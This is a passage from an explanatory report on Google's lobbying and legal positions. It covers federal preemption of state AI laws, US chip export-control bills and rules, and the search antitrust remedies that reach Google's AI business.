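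Congress has moved towards a narrower bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. As of late November 2026 no federal preemption law for AI was in force, and Democrats will control the House from January.

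### What connects Google to the moratorium

Google's own public statements support a national rule, but none of those described here endorses the ten-year ban. The clearest statement by an executive came from Sundar Pichai on *Fox News Sunday* on 30 November 2025, while Congress was still considering the defence bill. He said that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and that guardrails would be "better done at the national level", according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*. His complaint was wider than the March request because it covered AI bills in general. He did not ask for a moratorium in the remarks that Fox Business reported.

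By June 2026 Google had softened its tone. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, introduced a new policy paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. In the paper, the company says it has supported state legislation requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Fifteen months earlier, it had asked the administration to preempt state laws on frontier models, such as these. The two positions are compatible if Google accepts such laws only until a federal one replaces them. The paper calls for the federal government to be the lead jurisdiction on national security issues, but does not explicitly ask it to override state laws.

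Google's trade groups went further than Google did. INCOMPAS, whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, lobbied for the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, called the ban "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". The US Chamber of Commerce also supported it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, companies largely left it to trade groups to push for the ban, though a Microsoft vice president argued publicly against 50 conflicting state approaches.

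A trade group's position is weaker evidence of what Google wanted than a position Google took itself. INCOMPAS also represents energy and law firms, and a member may disagree with a group's position or just not object to it. Still, Google belonged to a group that was openly lobbying for the ban, and it did not distance itself when a newspaper asked.

That newspaper, the *Financial Times*, reported on 18 June 2025, from unnamed sources, that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ban. None of the four companies would comment, according to AppleInsider. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* refers to lobbyists for the companies, while AppleInsider says INCOMPAS did the lobbying on its members' behalf. If AppleInsider is right, the report adds little to what Pickering said openly. Both outlets were summarising the *Financial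 Times* article, so neither independently confirms it.

In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named Google, OpenAI and Meta among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. The article makes it more likely that Google privately favoured broad preemption, but it covers the months after the Senate vote. Google's support for the ten-year ban itself is therefore plausible and has been reported, but the company has not confirmed it.

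### The argument over one national rule

The economic case for a national rule is about cost and speed. Pichai and Pickering argue that fifty sets of requirements would slow American companies while Chinese competitors move ahead. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas made a constitutional case at a House hearing described in Digital Liberty's *Choosing America Over California in AI*. He argued that the constitutional order does not allow one state to interfere substantially with another. This argument has some force for frontier models. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so a strict California law could set the terms for people in Texas, who had no vote on it. The argument has less force for rules on how a local employer or hospital uses AI, because a state can enforce those within its own borders.

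State officials and members of Congress from both parties opposed the moratorium. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* (2025) describes the objections of state attorneys general and warns that a moratorium might leave a "regulatory vacuum" just as many states were starting to enforce protections. California House Democrats (2025) called the moratorium "sweeping" in a letter to Senate leaders. Greene, a Republican, argued that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years. Matsui (2025), a congressional letter, objected that the funding condition would punish communities for insisting on reasonable safeguards and delay broadband projects unrelated to AI.

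Trahan agreed with the industry at a 2025 hearing that a patchwork of state laws is bad for business, but she rejected a moratorium, according to TechTarget. She also accused large technology companies of lobbying against federal privacy bills that would have replaced state laws whenever those bills contained measures they disliked. If she is right, a company can call for a national standard while helping to prevent one, and it would suit that company to have state laws preempted with no federal standard in their place.

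Google responds to the worry about a legal vacuum by arguing that existing law already covers AI, because an act that is illegal without AI is illegal with it. This argument works for fraud or discrimination, but not for duties that have no equivalent in older law, such as testing a model before release for its usefulness in cyberattacks. In March 2025 Google offered only voluntary evaluations for this kind of risk. In its 2026 paper, Google goes further and proposes an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would set and enforce safety standards for frontier developers and receive annual audits.

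Critics still object to letting federal rules displace stronger state ones. Tech Oversight (2026) said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would give Google and its rivals more power. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed both versions, replied in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that advice from researchers and civil society groups had produced a more targeted bill. In November 2026 Trahan moved closer to the critics by proposing "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Developers would then still face different rules in different states, the problem Pichai wanted a national standard to solve.

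## What did Google seek on chip exports and on antitrust remedies that reach its AI business?

Google has several interests in the rules on AI chips, some of which conflict. It buys chips from Nvidia, the leading maker, and designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it uses to train its Gemini models and rents to other developers. Its cloud business also sells computing power to foreign customers, often from data centres abroad. A law that kept more Nvidia chips in the United States might make it easier for Google to buy them, while a law restricting foreign data centres or customers could reduce its sales. Google's March 2025 response to the White House mainly reflected its interests as a cloud company.

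### The AI diffusion rule

The response criticised one rule by name, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies, in the first tier, could import advanced chips fairly freely. Most of the world was in the second tier, where the rule capped imports. Countries such as China, in the third tier, remained largely shut out. A large American cloud company could obtain a general authorisation to build abroad but had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

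These limits applied even to data centres that an American company owned and ran. Google told the White House that the rule might undermine the administration's economic goals by "imposing disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It supported the rule's national security aims and promised a more detailed analysis by the comment deadline of 15 May. Google wrote that the rule's effects "may be counterproductive" and did not explicitly ask for repeal. Fortune (2025) reported that Google did not like the rule "at all", which is stronger than Google's own wording.

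Google also wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, to have enough money and staff, use AI to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers, and issue licences faster. It asked officials to work with other governments on enforcement and to consider "wider ecosystem issues" beyond limits on hardware. A better-funded bureau would catch more smuggling and would also process Google's own licence applications sooner. In its public summary, Google said controls should let America "export and provide AI services in foreign markets", a phrase that covers cloud rental as well as chip sales.

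Anthropic, in which Google held a large stake, took the opposite side. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said the company "strongly supports" the rule and urged the administration to keep and strengthen it. According to Fortune, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on how many Nvidia H100 chips second-tier countries could import. It also wanted controls extended to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with existing rules.

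In May 2025 the administration announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* (2025). This relieved Google of the burden it had complained about. It is unknown how much Google's objection mattered, because Nvidia and Microsoft had also publicly criticised the rule, and the new administration had its own reasons to discard a Biden policy.

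Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, complained in January 2026 that Trump had dropped the rule without replacing it, leaving nothing that clearly prevented foreign adversaries from using American chips remotely. One of the three chip bills in Google's 2025 filings deals with remote use.

### Renting chips from abroad

Export controls were written for goods that cross a border. If a Chinese company rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, it uses the chips without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat the sale of cloud computing as an export when the House took up the issue, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

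The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate such access, require licences for it and punish violations, but would not itself ban any rentals. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers access by "a foreign person" through a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered only people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the text the House considered has no such list. The Commerce Department's rules under the law would determine how many of Google's foreign customers it affected.

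Representative Bill Huizenga defended the bill's principle by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Under the bill, a cloud company might have to check who a customer is, who controls it and what it does with the chips. The penalties cover those who provide access as well as those who use it. The bill's definition includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", although prosecutors would still have to prove the state of mind that current law requires for criminal liability. The burden would be heaviest for a company that rents out chips at scale to customers it knows little about.

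The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. The administration has since addressed part of the problem through regulation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

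Google has no known public position on the Remote Access Security Act. Its complaint about burdens on cloud providers suggests it would want such rules to be narrow, but it made that complaint about a different measure. A cloud company could also prefer licences for a few risky customers to the diffusion rule's caps on whole countries.

### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, and require exporters to notify the government if chips were diverted or tampered with. Members of the House committee presented it as carrying out the AI Action Plan's recommendation on location verification.

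The burden on Google depends on which ways of confirming a chip's location the law accepts. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July, would have accepted several, including an on-site audit and a signal exchanged with a trusted server, which shows roughly how far away a chip is. It would also have accepted a periodic certificate from an American company stating that it could account for all its chips, provided that it kept continuous and secure control of them. The certificate would suit Google well because the company runs its own data centres. An amendment from late August, also held by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that permits location verification "using technology that is feasible and appropriate". A certificate alone might not satisfy that wording.

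If the definition of a covered chip included TPUs, which Google designs itself, the company would have duties as a chipmaker as well as a buyer. It would have to build the mechanism into its TPUs before shipping them to its foreign data centres.

In March 2026, the House committee approved a version of the bill that Huizenga said had benefited from "industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0. In July, Senate leaders planned to include the bill, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act in a package of changes to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act, which Google added to its filings in 2026, would give Congress a say in decisions on chip sales to countries such as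 China. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The defence bill then stalled until after the November elections, and Congress was still considering the chip measures in early December.

On 3 September 2026, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, urged congressional leaders in a letter to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), they argued that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology would lead foreign buyers to distrust it. This argument matters to a cloud company like Google, whose foreign customers must trust it with their data as well as trust its equipment. Google itself has no known position on the bill, and the letter came well after the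 2025 filings, so it cannot show what Google's lobbyists told Congress that year.

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have the most direct effect on who gets chips. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3150* (2025) was introduced on 6 November by three Republicans and three Democrats. To get a licence to sell advanced chips to countries of concern, companies would have to certify that American buyers had priority. According to PolicySoup's *S. 3150 (119th) Bill Overview*, the seller would have to give public notice, allow American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips, and certify that it had no unresolved backlog of American requests.

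Cloud companies would get two benefits, and Google could probably have used both. As buyers, they would have a first claim on chips that might otherwise go to China. As exporters, they could use an exemption for "trusted United States persons" shipping chips to certain non-adversary countries if the chips stayed under American control and met security and ownership conditions, according to ExecutiveGov.

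Google and Meta had taken no position on the bill as of November 2025, according to Reuters, which was summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report it could not immediately verify. The *Journal* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill, that Anthropic backed it, and that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) notes that the supporters favoured the trusted-buyer exemption, which would ease their operations abroad. Nvidia opposed the bill as needless interference in the market, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Some officials also doubted that the bill was necessary, since the Commerce Department could already restrict exports.

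Google's silence is harder to explain than Nvidia's opposition. Google sells and rents out its own chips, so it may not have wanted a rule about which customers must be served first. But Amazon also designs AI chips, and it reportedly supported the bill. Google may instead have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia, or expected the bill to fail. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations.

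Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that Washington would do more for America's lead by expanding clean energy for computing and attracting engineers. Google had made similar requests in March. The Senate included the GAIN AI proposal in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but the final bill left it out. The standalone Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026, and in July senators did not include it among the three measures they chose for the next defence bill.

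### The search case and its reach into AI

While Congress debated chips, Google was trying to limit what a court might order it to do. The Justice Department and a group of states had sued it in 2020 over its search business. In August 2024, federal district judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers. Those deals kept rivals from getting the users and search data they needed to improve.

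AI became an issue in the case at the remedies stage. The department argued that an order covering only traditional search would come too late, because people were starting to ask chatbots their questions. In November 2024 it proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser, share search data with competitors and stop paying for default placement. It also wanted Google to give up its stakes in AI companies that might compete with its search engine. That would have included its stake in Anthropic, which was about 14 percent according to court documents that the *New York Times* later obtained.

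Anthropic asked the court not to force Google to sell its stake in the company, arguing that losing Google's investment would weaken a competitor to Google. On 7 March 2025, under the Trump administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for that sale. It said a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. It still demanded that Google sell Chrome.

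Just before this, Google's representatives had met government lawyers and urged them to back away from a breakup, Bloomberg reported that week. A Google spokesperson said the company routinely met regulators about the case and was concerned that the proposals would harm the American economy and national security. The meeting may have contributed to the change on AI investments, but Anthropic's request gave the department a separate reason to make it. Google did not persuade the department to change its larger demand, which concerned Chrome.

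### Google's case, and the replies to it

Google's national security argument linked the remedies to competition with China. Kent Walker wrote in November 2024 that the Justice Department's proposal would chill Google's investment in AI and damage American technological leadership. As the remedies trial opened in April 2025, Google again warned that the proposals would hold back American innovation during a race with China. The reasoning is that a country needs large, well-funded companies to stay ahead, so weakening one helps foreign rivals.

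Government lawyers replied that competition among American companies was the better source of innovation. Gail Slater, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that without strong remedies Google could control much of the internet for another decade, including new technologies such as AI. The department also proposed limiting data sharing to competitors that posed no risk to national security, which weakens the claim that the remedies would hand American technology to China. Google's argument is stronger against a remedy that would cut its research budget than against a ban on exclusive contracts, which would not affect its engineers or computing power.

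In court, Google relied more on the state of the market, citing the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT as proof that Google had no monopoly in AI chatbots and that rivals could find users without its help. Its proposed remedy would have loosened its distribution contracts but let it keep paying for placement. Sundar Pichai testified that the data-sharing proposal was so broad that it would amount to a forced sale of the search business, because competitors could use the data to copy Google's technology.

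In response, the department cited Google's own conduct. A Google executive testified that the company had begun paying Samsung in January 2025 to install the Gemini app on its phones. The government thought this looked like Google's old search strategy applied to a new product. Google replied that the agreement was not exclusive, so Samsung could offer other assistants.

AI rivals gave the government useful evidence but wanted different remedies. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that Google had refused OpenAI's request for access to its search technology, which he said would help OpenAI build a better product faster. He also said OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome. An executive from Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, described how Google's contracts had made it harder for the company to reach phone users. Perplexity nevertheless opposed the sale of Chrome and wanted phone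 makers to be free to choose. Both companies stood to gain from the remedies they favoured, so their evidence about the obstacles they faced is more useful than their views on remedies.

### The September 2025 decision and the appeals

Mehta issued his remedies decision on 2 September 2025. He refused to order the sale of Chrome and let Google keep paying for placement, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users interact with results, and to sell them search results for a limited period. In December he limited default agreements for search and AI apps to one year.

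The judge accepted much of what Google said about AI competition. He was cautious about breaking up the company because well-funded AI companies were now challenging it in a way that traditional search engines had not. He also cited their arrival as a reason to include Gemini in the order, so that Google could not use the same kind of contract to dominate the next market. Google avoided the remedies it had fought hardest, but the order still covered its AI business. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, said the remedies would not force enough change.

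Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data-sharing requirements in the meantime. The Justice Department and most of the states filed their own appeal in February.

### Antitrust in the lobbying reports

Almost none of this dispute appears in Google's filings. The fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report* lists "Competition regulation and antitrust law, domestically and internationally" and "Openness and competition in online services and devices". Google did not have to report its talks with the Justice Department about the search case, because contacts about court cases are exempt.

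The only bill in that section is the AMERICA Act (S. 1073), which concerns advertising, not AI. The bill, sponsored by Republican Senator Mike Lee, would stop the largest digital advertising companies from owning several parts of the system for buying, selling and auctioning online ads. Google owns tools at each stage. In April 2025, in a separate case, a federal judge in Virginia ruled that the company had illegally monopolised parts of that system. The bill could impose a breakup like the one the Justice Department was seeking in that case. Google had an obvious reason to oppose the bill, but it did not state a position in the filing.
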